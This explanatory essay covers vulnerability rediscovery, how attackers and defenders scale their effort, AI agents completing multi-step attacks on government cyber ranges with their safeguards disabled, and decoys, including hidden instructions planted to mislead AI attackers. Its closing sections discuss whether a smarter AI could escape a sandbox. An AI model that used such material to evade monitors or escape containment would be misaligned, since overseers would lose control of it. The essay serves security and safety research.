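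Biologists can also estimate a population by hunting for a fixed time, keeping what they catch, and then hunting again for just as long. If they catch 78 frogs and then 57, the catch has fallen by 27%, which implies that the 78 frogs removed were about 27% of the population, so there were about 290 at the start. Fixing flaws likewise removes them from the supply. If searchers work equally hard every month and their finds hardly decline, the supply is too large to use up.

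Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had already looked for such a decline in the rate of discovery, using 1,391 flaws from an American government index. He found no reliable downward trend in any of the four operating systems he examined separately. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data showed a decline but exaggerated it, because a program released two years earlier can't yet have yielded a five-year-old flaw. Even that estimate implied that half of the flaws would remain after about three years (the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another). Rescorla had no measure of how hard people were searching, so a steady number of finds could also mean that more people were searching a shrinking supply.

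He also argued that announcing a flaw can do more harm than good, because attackers read the announcement and many users are slow to install the fix. Disclosure reduces break-ins only if

p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Private harm is the damage while only a few attackers know about it, and public harm is the damage after the announcement. Suppose an announcement leads to 1,000 break-ins, and secret use beforehand would have added 200. Disclosure then pays only if p is above 83%. If flaws are dense, p is close to zero.

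Rescorla acknowledged that his data couldn't show that finding flaws is useless. His argument doesn't apply to flaws that attackers are already using, and it weakens if users install fixes quickly or a company can repair a flaw without revealing it. On a mailing list, a reader objected that in his experience different people find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

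Ozment (2005) disputed both of Rescorla's main points. In the old code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, the rate of flaw reports was falling, though more slowly than he had first estimated. He also found that flaw hunters do discover the same flaws, with a rediscovery rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

### How often two people find the same flaw

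Two studies in 2017 measured rediscovery with more data. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) gained access to the records of a private group they called BUSBY. Its researchers find flaws and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and made public.

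In *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and counted how many someone else had found independently before the fix became public. They included only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity ones.

| Flaws | Time allowed for a second find | Share that someone else found |
|---|---|---|
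| BUSBY's exploits | 90 days | 0.87% |
| BUSBY's exploits | 1 year | 5.76% |
| BUSBY's exploits | 14 years | about 40% |
| OpenSSL | until the public fix | 3.4% |
| Chrome | until the public fix | 10.8% |
| Firefox | until the public fix | 14% |
| Android | until the public fix | 21.9% |

The rates differ partly because each set of flaws had different finders. People who report flaws for credit or a reward often search the same popular products with similar tools. One of the finders in the Chrome data was Google's own automatic tester, which feeds a program junk data until it crashes. BUSBY's researchers may look for other kinds of flaws with other methods. Ablon and Bogart note that automatic testing and manual analysis often find different flaws.

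The rates also depend on how repeat finds are counted. An earlier version of the Harvard study had rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, mainly because it included duplicates from Google's tester and repeat reports from the same person. The Harvard count also stops when a fix comes out, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. More than 60% of the repeat finds in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so the figures can't show how many people would have found the same flaws over several years.

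RAND's yearly figure is the median of rates that varied widely, and it probably understates an exploit's risk of becoming public in its first years. At a steady 5.76% a year, a quarter of the exploits would take almost five years to become public. In a separate analysis of 127 exploits, Ablon and Bogart found that a quarter became public within a year and a half, although the samples differ. The average life expectancy in that analysis was still 6.9 years, and a quarter of the exploits survived for more than 9.5.

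Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND sample was small and possibly unusual. The RAND study also measures how often secret flaws become public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. The Harvard data can't measure this second rate either, since they include only flaws that people reported.

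When the rediscovery rate is high, an attacker's stock of secret flaws quickly loses its value, and a defender's fix has a good chance of removing a flaw that an attacker already has or would soon have found. When the rate is low, attackers can keep their stock for years, and most fixes remove flaws that a given attacker never had.

A low rate of overlap may mean that flaws are very hard to find rather than dense, as Ablon and Bogart explain. If only a few remain, each fix still removes a large share of them. In a model by Katie Moussouris of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, attackers' and defenders' finds overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*. Mature products are unlikely to have more than ten times as many flaws as young ones, so the more natural explanation is that their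 flaws are harder to find.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. Their model counts the zero-days an attacker obtains, meaning flaws that the attacker finds and the defender doesn't:

zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

N is the total number of flaws, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. The fraction (N − D) ÷ N is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. The table applies the formula to software with 1,000 flaws.

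| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker finds half as many | If the attacker finds as many | If the attacker finds twice as many, up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 90 | 180 |
| 250 | 94 | 188 | 375 |
| 500 | 125 | 250 | 500 |
| 750 | 94 | 188 | 250 |
| 900 | 45 | 90 | 100 |
| 999 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found half of the flaws, the number of zero-days starts to fall, because the defender already knows a growing share of the attacker's new finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian falls very early in this pattern, since Brian has found only 1% of the bugs.

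Rediscovery rates roughly indicate what share of flaws real defenders have found. In the model, the share of the attacker's flaws that the defender also finds is D ÷ N. If BUSBY is the attacker and everyone who publishes flaws is the defender, that share was about 6% in a year and 40% over 14 years. Both are below half, so more searching on both sides would have helped BUSBY. These figures cover only one group's stock of flaws and date from before AI could do much of the searching.

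Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- At any single point, full coverage by the defender stops the attack there, just as a fix makes a flaw useless.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap in at least one place.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

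The second condition is the hardest to meet. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that ships can meet it against missiles, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they filled the sky. If each interceptor works 90% of the time and both sides fire equal numbers, on average one missile in ten gets through, or ten in 100. The number that get through keeps growing as both sides fire more. A security barrier that stops a fixed share of attacks also lets more through as attacks increase, whereas fixing a flaw stops every attack that depends on it.

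For simplicity, the model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that finds rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left, and that no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that if both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. Diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern, but they can greatly increase the effort needed for the last stage. In Anderson's version of the search, testers keep coming across bugs they already know. To leave an equally active attacker with one zero-day out of 1,000 flaws, the defender would then need about seven times as much effort as in the simpler model.

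An analysis that leaves out new flaws treats software as having a fixed number of openings to search, but the number isn't fixed in any real product that is still growing.

### The AI search for flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe treated better search tools as an increase in effort by both sides. They expected automation to help attackers up to a point and then to help defenders. But they noted that attackers and defenders might find the same flaws more often with automatic tools than with human searchers, which would favor defenders from the start.

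By August 2026, AI was finding serious flaws in large numbers. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* describes an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that found more than 400 flaws through which a program could gain extra powers over the kernel, the central part of an operating system. People had already searched that code for years, so finding this many more is evidence against the idea that flaws in such code are nearly exhausted.

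But a total like this can't show whether the supply of flaws is shrinking, because that takes at least two searches with equal effort. Developers could run the frog test by giving one model the same budget before and after a round of repairs. If it found 400 flaws the first time and 300 the second, the original supply would have been about 1,600.

Defenders could nearly exhaust the flaws that one model can find, but a stronger model may later find others that the first one couldn't.

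Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *The Defender's Window* that defenders have a short time to act before attackers catch up. OpenAI sells some of the tools he recommends, though he notes that competitors offer others. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI began releasing its models' cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Other companies then released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with capabilities only a few months behind. Brockman wants defenders to use this time to search their own systems for flaws, fix them and automate more of their security work. He thinks AI may favor defenders in the longer run, because models can learn to write more secure code and to prove mathematically that software is safe.

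He tried the approach on his personal website. An AI agent found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, many of them probably harmless on their own, and repaired them in about an hour. One repair was to remove an insecure software library. The site was simple, and he could approve every change himself. A company has to make sure a repair doesn't break other programs, so it can't expect the same speed.

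A head start changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation because only the defender's effort rises at first. Suppose each side has found 100 of 1,000 flaws, which leaves the attacker with 90 zero-days. If the defender uses early access to find 500, the attacker's total falls to 50. If the attacker then gets equally good tools and also finds 500, the total rises to 250. The head start would have lasting value only if the defender found a much larger share, or if both sides' tools found mostly the same flaws.

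There is some reason to expect such overlap, because programs written by different AI models tend to fail on the same inputs. Models that miss the same flaws will also tend to find the same ones. This similarity makes one AI a poor check on another, but it would help defenders who search first.

In *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier reproduces a forecast by the security writer Daniel Miessler, who predicts that attackers will have the advantage for three to five years, and for much longer against weaker teams. After that, Miessler expects defenders to benefit from knowing their own systems better than outsiders do. Both he and Brockman expect defenders to end up ahead, but Brockman's forecast depends on defenders using early access well.

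### Finding is faster than fixing

In the model, a flaw stops being a threat as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone must write, test and distribute a fix, and every user must install it. Futurum Group reports that in 2026 Anthropic found the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them. A typical serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, and software makers had patched 75 of 530 reported issues, or 14%. Most of the flaws were therefore still open, though some of the reports may have been recent, and the share eventually patched could be much higher.

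The Cloud Security Alliance also says that attackers may adapt in days or weeks while defenders often need months, so finding more flaws reduces risk only if defenders can fix them. Suppose finding a flaw takes 30 days, writing a patch takes 14, and installing it takes a company 60. If AI cuts the search to one day, the total falls from 104 days to 75. Halving the installation time instead would cut the total to 74.

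Faster discovery can increase the danger for a while. Attackers can learn that a flaw exists from its published fix, and Rescorla mentioned persistent rumors that they study fixes to work out what was wrong. If software makers issue 100 fixes a month and a company takes two months to install each one, it has about 200 publicly known flaws open at any time. If AI triples the number of fixes, the company has about 600. A company that installs fixes in three days would have only about 30 at that higher rate. Attackers don't need to search for these flaws, so the slow company may be easier to attack during the rush to repair than before it.

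The time available to install fixes may also shrink. BUSBY's researchers usually took about three weeks to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and they finished almost a third of their exploits within a week. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will let attackers develop exploits sooner, so organizations slow to repair their systems would have to become faster than today's best defenders. Many of these organizations have spent little on security because they assumed attackers had no strong reason to target them. The paper predicts that they will spend more, but probably only after suffering substantial damage.

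Developers keep adding code. Geer (2019) cites an estimate from the security company Veracode of 0.1 exploitable flaws per thousand lines, so a million new lines would add about 100. Suppose a product grows by a million lines a year and defenders remove half of its flaws at the end of each year. The number of flaws would eventually swing between 200 before each removal and 100 after it, however long they kept searching. If they removed 90% a year, it would swing between about 111 and 11. Ten times as much new code of the same quality would multiply these counts by ten. Memory-safe languages reduce the number of flaws per line, and Brockman says OpenAI aims to eliminate some classes of flaw from new code.

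Changing code can also remove flaws by accident. Of BUSBY's 207 exploits, 21 stopped working on current versions because developers had rewritten the code, apparently without noticing the flaw. Another 13 relied on flaws in products their makers no longer maintained. Ablon and Bogart note that because such products hardly change, each flaw found in them does reduce the number left to discover. But the makers won't fix these flaws, so Ablon and Bogart recommend that defenders phase out the old software and move users to newer versions.

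## Whether a long chain of steps still stops a capable attacker

As long as new flaws keep appearing, some intruders will get a foothold, and the defender then depends on the steps between the foothold and the target. In the earlier example, an intruder with a 20% chance of being noticed at each of ten steps got through unseen 11% of the time. That figure is for one attempt by an intruder who never fails for any other reason. Real results also depend on how reliably the attacker completes each step, the number of attempts, and whether anyone acts on an alarm.

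### Repeated tries and unanswered alarms

Suppose the same intruder can start again after each failure at no cost. The chance that at least one of ten tries goes unseen from beginning to end is

1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 68%

as it was for ten separate intruders. To prevent this, defenders must keep the intruder out after the alarm. The table shows how the result changes with the share of noticed tries that end in permanent expulsion.

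| Noticed tries that end in permanent expulsion | Chance that the intruder succeeds within ten tries |
|---|---|
| All | 11% |
| Half | 19% |
| One in five | 36% |
| One in ten | 48% |
| None | 68% |

The table assumes that defenders at least interrupt every attempt they notice. If they ignore an alarm, the intruder doesn't have to start again.

Longer chains help defenders less when repeated tries take little effort. If the intruder is never expelled, 100 tries can restore the chance of success to about 69%, even with 20 steps instead of ten.

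Failed tries can even help the attacker. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that saved time and money by using the progress an earlier, different model had made on the same system. It warns that agents may exploit a system faster and more cheaply than tests suggest if its owner has only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack. In that case the tries are not independent, and 68% is too low.

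Defenders sometimes see an intruder and fail to respond. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), a report by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, describes an exercise in which the agency's red team of professional attackers broke into a real organization's network with its permission. The organization found early traces of the team but did not act on them promptly, and the team went on to take control of the Windows network and reach sensitive business systems. CISA concluded that the organization had relied too heavily on software that monitors individual computers and had too few protections on the network between them.

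CISA reported that in another exercise, defenders noticed nothing throughout the first phase, although the red team had gained full control of the Windows network. The organization could work out the extent of the intrusion only by combining all its sources of data. It needed better detection, whereas the organization in the first exercise needed to respond faster to what it had detected. Two exercises can't show how common either failure is.

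### AI agents on simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI agents can get through an attack without human help. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks for practicing attacks and defenses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

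With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 completed an average of only 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A few months later, two models finished the whole chain in some of their runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range.

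| Range | Steps | Defenses | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 | None active | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | 32 | None active | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7 | None active | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No set route | Automated protection, no security team | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | No set route | Automated protection, no security team | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
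| Zero Energy | No set route | Automated protection, no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, completing the chain in six runs out of ten would require a success rate of about 98.4% per step. A model can reach that rate while making many mistakes, because it can retry steps. An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts, but gets six attempts at each step, completes about 98.4% of its steps. A long chain is therefore a much weaker obstacle to an agent that can recover from mistakes than to one that can't.

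The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment, has seven steps, yet the same model completed it half as often as The Last Ones. If we again assume that every step is equally difficult, the model's success rate was about 84% per step. A defender may therefore gain more from one step that attackers find hard than from ten easy ones.

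An attacker with more computing power can make more attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and found that results would probably keep improving with more, especially for recent models.

AISI also tests models on shorter, separate tasks, which it measures by how long they take human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task a leading model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or not quite threefold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time.

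Zero Energy was a harder test because AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, says he expected it to hold "for a lot longer."

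The newer model was also faster and cheaper. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, so money would rarely limit how many times an attacker could try to breach a valuable target.

AISI's setup favored the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking. A configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended, so Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test as beginning roughly where an attacker with a foothold would begin. One built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. The range had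 no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve it.

### What changes when someone is watching

The lack of a security team matters most for the intruder's dilemma, because on all three ranges a model could fail at a step and try again without anyone shutting it out.

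Suppose instead that defenders notice 5% of attempts and that an alarm ends the attack. An agent that gets every step right the first time finishes a 32-step chain unseen 19% of the time. An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts needs two per step on average, and it finishes unseen about 4% of the time. Without defenders, both agents would finish every time given a large enough budget. The completion rates on AISI's ranges therefore measure skill and persistence, and can't show how often the same models would succeed against defenders who respond.

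There is some evidence that stealth improves more slowly than skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of task.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Separate network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
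| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra's success rate on multi-stage scenarios more than doubled, while its results on evasion hardly changed. The last three rows come from a suite of only 22 tasks, so the evasion figures rest on few tests, and they don't measure the chance of staying hidden at one step of a real attack. Still, an evaluation that counted only completed attacks would have missed the difference between the two results.

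In the same results, GPT-6 Astra completed an average of 59% of its attempts at the ten multi-stage scenarios, but repeated tries let it complete nine of them at least once.

In 20 experiments, AI defenders protected two other simulated networks against AI attackers. All ten experiments on a company network ended with between two and 12 compromised machines, while all ten on a military network ended in a successful defense or a stalemate, whichever model defended it. Active defenders were therefore not enough on their own, and the network seems to have mattered more than the model defending it.

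RAND argues that tests on passive systems are close to losing their value because models now solve so many of them, and that evaluations should include active defenders. In its report on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, AISI said it planned to add active defenses to its ranges. The next version of Zero Energy will test entry from outside separately from movement after a foothold, which should help show where a chain of barriers still stops an attacker.

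### How long real intruders go unnoticed

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) measures how quickly organizations notice real break-ins, using more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median intrusion went unnoticed by the affected organization for 14 days, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who had obtained technical jobs at the companies.

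Over a longer period, detection has become much faster. Fixed Intel, a website that summarizes security news, gives a median detection time of 146 days for 2015. Figures for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's data or threaten to publish it and demand payment, suggest that part of the improvement may come from attackers who announce themselves.

| Who first alerted the organization | All cases | Ransomware cases |
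|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Organizations found the evidence themselves more often than in 2024, when they did so in 43% of cases. But in nearly half of all cases they still did not, and a ransom note usually arrives too late to prevent the damage. A short time to detection can therefore mean either that defenders were quick or that the attacker had already finished.

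These figures cover only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so they leave out every intrusion that nobody has discovered. The number left out could be large. If 40 of every 100 intrusions are never found, the median for all 100 is the time by which defenders have found 50 of the other 60, whereas the median for known cases is the time by which they have found 30.

Even in the known cases, a capable attacker has plenty of time. If an intrusion has the same chance of discovery in every hour, and half of all intrusions stay hidden for at least 14 days, an attack that takes 15.4 hours finishes unnoticed about 97% of the time. The real figure for an AI agent could be lower, because most company networks are larger than Zero Energy, so the attack might take longer, and because an agent that makes more attempts per hour also leaves more traces per hour. But defenders can't rely on a long chain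 of steps to stop an attack that takes hours if they usually need days to discover it.

Attackers have already sped up part of the chain. Some criminal groups specialize in breaking in and then hand their access to other groups, who carry out the damaging part of the attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, therefore advises defenders to treat routine alarms as urgent.

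When intruders move slowly, the traces that Bejtlich's argument depends on may disappear. Organizations commonly keep activity logs for 90 days, but Mandiant found that intrusions involving one stealthy program lasted 393 days on average. By the time defenders notice such an intrusion, they may be unable to find out how it began. Some of these intruders stay on network equipment that can't run the usual monitoring software, so adding steps there gives defenders few extra chances to notice them.

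### Decoys and professional attackers

Decoys can shorten the time to detection because ordinary users have no reason to touch them. *The Tularosa Study*, the largest known experiment of this kind on professional attackers, tested both decoys and the effect of telling attackers that decoys might exist.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed results from 123 professional red-teamers. Each worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. They were told that they already had a foothold and should collect as much useful information as possible. Half of the groups also faced 50 decoys, which looked like real machines in a scan but resisted every attack. Half of the groups had an extra sentence in their instructions, "There may be deception on the network."

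| Group | Participants | Average number of successful exploits reported |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 |
| Warning only | 28 | 4.8 |
| Decoys only | 30 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 |

Participants reported significantly fewer successes when decoys were present. They aimed commands at an average of 23 real machines instead of 32, and more than half of their commands aimed at a particular machine went to a decoy. Six participants in the decoy groups copied valuable files from the network, compared with 13 in the other groups, but this difference was just short of statistically significant.

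The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, even though the average for the group that received only the warning is much lower in the table. Some participants in that group blamed their failures on decoys that didn't exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect the simulated network was too tidy for the warning to work well, because a real network has more oddities that an attacker could mistake for traps.

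Combining the warning with decoys changed behavior the most. Warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for the others, and they set off more alarms in total. They apparently went looking for the deception. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who had no warning. The researchers take this as a sign that warned participants made less progress, although some may have become harder to fool. One participant wrote that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy). That person was the only one to correctly identify any decoys, but also mistook several real machines for fakes.

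Every participant who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine, which is the most useful result for a defender. But no human defenders took part, so the experiment shows only that defenders would have had a chance to respond. Participants also faced no punishment for getting caught and had only one day, while more than half said their usual assignments lasted a week or longer. A patient attacker with more to lose might have avoided more of the decoys. But more realistic decoys, which let an attacker appear to break in, might have fooled attackers for longer.

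### Turning extra options into risks

Any machine an attacker tries could be a decoy, as in the earlier example of 20 decoys among 100 machines, but how much that helps depends on how the defender responds when the attacker hits one. Suppose one in ten real machines would let the attacker get further, and the attacker picks machines at random from a large network. The table shows the chance of finding a useful machine within 20 picks.

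| Share of machines that are decoys | If touching a decoy ends the attack | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| 10% | 47% | 85% |
| 20% | 29% | 81% |
| 50% | 9% | 64% |

An attacker with 200 picks instead of 20 almost always succeeds if nobody stops them. If touching a decoy ends the attack, the extra picks hardly help, because the attacker has usually touched one long before using them all. Protection then depends on the proportion of decoys, so the defender must add more as the network grows. If nobody responds when the attacker touches a decoy, decoys mainly waste the attacker's time, which matters little to an attacker with cheap automated labor.

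Researchers have begun testing whether AI agents can tell decoys from real machines. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents sometimes kept acting on traps they said they had recognized. The 2026 paper describes a defense that uses an AI model to plan decoys from an application's source code. Once a visitor's behavior identifies it as an attacker, the system sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application, without waiting for a person to respond. Even a working exploit then reaches only the copy.

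Some researchers also plant hidden instructions in decoys to mislead AI attackers. *Optional Traps* (2026) uses only ordinary fake assets and fake login details, so that the defense doesn't depend on how a particular model reacts to instructions. It also addresses a weakness in many earlier trials. Defenders who install decoys often repair real flaws at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of both to the decoys. *Optional Traps* therefore includes a comparison network with the same repairs but no decoys.

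Knowledge of deception may matter more for AI attackers than it did for the red-teamers. *Rouxii* (2026) found that the effect of decoys depended sharply on whether the attacking agent could reason about deception. Agents without that ability fell for decoys in several software frameworks, but an agent with it could exploit widely used decoys. The Tularosa participants received only one vague sentence, which seems to have made them look for traps without teaching them how to recognize any. The agents in *Rouxii* ran on openly available general-purpose models, so the size of the effect for the strongest commercial models is unknown.

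## Whether a larger option set favors the more capable side

A decoy gives the defender an extra option, but its value depends on whether the attacker can recognize it. Game theory has a textbook result about extra options in zero-sum games, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. A side's guaranteed result is the best average it can secure whatever the opponent does:

guaranteed result = max over own plans (min over opponent's plans (average result))

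A side's guaranteed result is what it gets by choosing the plan whose worst case is least bad, assuming the opponent makes the most damaging reply. A side that gets new options can still use all its old plans, so its guaranteed result can't fall. If the opponent gets new options, each plan's worst case comes from a longer list of replies, so the guaranteed result can't rise.

A more open system usually gives both sides new options, so the number of options alone does not determine which side gains.

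Outside zero-sum games, an extra option can hurt the side that has it. Suppose criminals lock a company's data and demand $30,000 to unlock it, when restoring it would cost the company $50,000. Paying is then cheaper, so criminals who expect payment have a reason to attack. If the company had no way to pay, the criminals wouldn't have that reason. A guarantee also does little for a side that can't find the plan to achieve it.

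### One guard and many gates

Suppose a compound has n gates and one guard, and an attacker gets one try. The guard does best to pick a gate at random, because favoring one would leave the others less protected. The attacker then gets in with probability 1 − 1/n. If every route also passes an inner door that fails with probability b, the attacker's chance is

b × (1 − 1/n)

The table uses an inner door that fails 10% of the time.

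| Gates | Attacker's chance with the guard alone | With the guard and the inner door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 9.99% |

The first few extra gates help the attacker a lot, but going from ten to 1,000 adds less than one percentage point to the attacker's chance in the last column. The inner door cuts that chance by the same proportion however many gates there are. With ten gates, a second guard would lower the chance from 9% to 8%, while an inner door that failed half as often would lower it to 4.5%.

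A shared door can also limit the chance of a breach when an attacker tries every path. In the earlier example of 1,000 paths with three barriers each, that chance was 63%. With 10,000 such paths it is almost 100%, and adding a separate fourth barrier to each path lowers it only to 63%. A single door across all the paths lowers it to 10% if the door either holds against every try or fails against all of them. The 10% limit no longer applies if each try is a fresh chance to get through.

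Now suppose the compound has an eleventh gate that only the attacker knows about. The guard never stands there, so only the inner door can stop the attacker, and it still stops nine tries in ten. If the route through that gate also avoids the inner door, the attacker always succeeds. So to be safe, the defender needs to know that every route goes through the inner door.

### Options the defender never listed

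The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people can seldom know all the options open to an opponent smarter than they are. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), he calls an agent uncontainable in some domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or predict sharply what it can and can't do. A top chess program is uncontainable within the game because a novice can't foresee its moves, but the novice does know that it won't reach out and knock over the board.

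An agent can be unpredictable because it is more capable. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves. Yudkowsky adds that a less capable agent can also surprise people if it searches a part of the domain that they find hard to explore.

*Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an article from the now-defunct explanatory website Arbital, lists ways to win a real chess match outside the rules. A player with a strong position on the board could still lose if the opponent bribed the referees, switched pieces when the player wasn't looking, or sabotaged the cameras so that the player seemed to have cheated.

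*Rich domain* defines richness relative to the intelligence of the people judging it, so a domain that looks narrow to its designers may not be. It advises designers to assume that a smarter opponent will exploit the smallest loophole, and to flag every point where a design relies on the opponent having few options. In one of its examples, an evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the ones that work best, was searching for a clock circuit and turned transistors into a radio. It found this option outside the intended design without any understanding of radio.

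A defender who stacks barriers is still vulnerable to a path that has none. Suppose the known paths give an attacker a 1% chance of success in total, and there is also a 20% chance that the attacker finds an unguarded path the defender overlooked. The attacker's overall chance of success is about 21%, and making the known paths ten times safer lowers it only to about 20%. A more capable attacker is more likely to find such a path, so the gap between the risk the defender has measured and the true risk grows with the attacker's ability.

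A defender who sees an opponent's plan might still not recognize some of the ways it could work. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a 10th-century person who sees the blueprint of an air conditioner. Without knowing how pressure relates to temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, that person would have no reason to expect the machine to cool a house. A reviewer may likewise approve an opponent's plan because they don't know the facts that make it work.

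These arguments give good reason to expect unlisted paths, but they don't show how often an attacker will find one. Arbital gives at least a one in three chance that people could not contain a superintelligence whose options go beyond reporting whether mathematical statements are provable. This figure makes the words "almost all" precise, but it isn't based on any measurement. It also concerns an agent far more capable than people in general, whereas most attackers are more capable than defenders only in some respects, if at all.

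### Limits that cleverness does not move

Some limits hold no matter what strategy an opponent devises. No player can beat a competent opponent at tic-tac-toe through moves on the board alone. *Strong uncontainability* also accepts that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, because people know the rules of chemistry precisely and understand the physics behind them. For the other side, it argues from history that people in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, although they were biologically the same, and that it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know all the real laws of nature.

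Encryption can provide a limit of this kind. A one-time pad combines a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Every possible message of that length then fits the scrambled text equally well, so a more capable eavesdropper learns no more about the contents than a less capable one. Everyday encryption uses much shorter keys. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years, but the system is safe only if no shortcut exists. In both cases an attacker may still steal the key or read the message on the recipient's screen.

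Physical separation is also a limit of this kind, but only on the channels the owner has cut. People still carry files and advice in and out. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether anyone could reasonably be closer to 20% or 80% confident of having contained an AI in a sandbox without rich ways to communicate.

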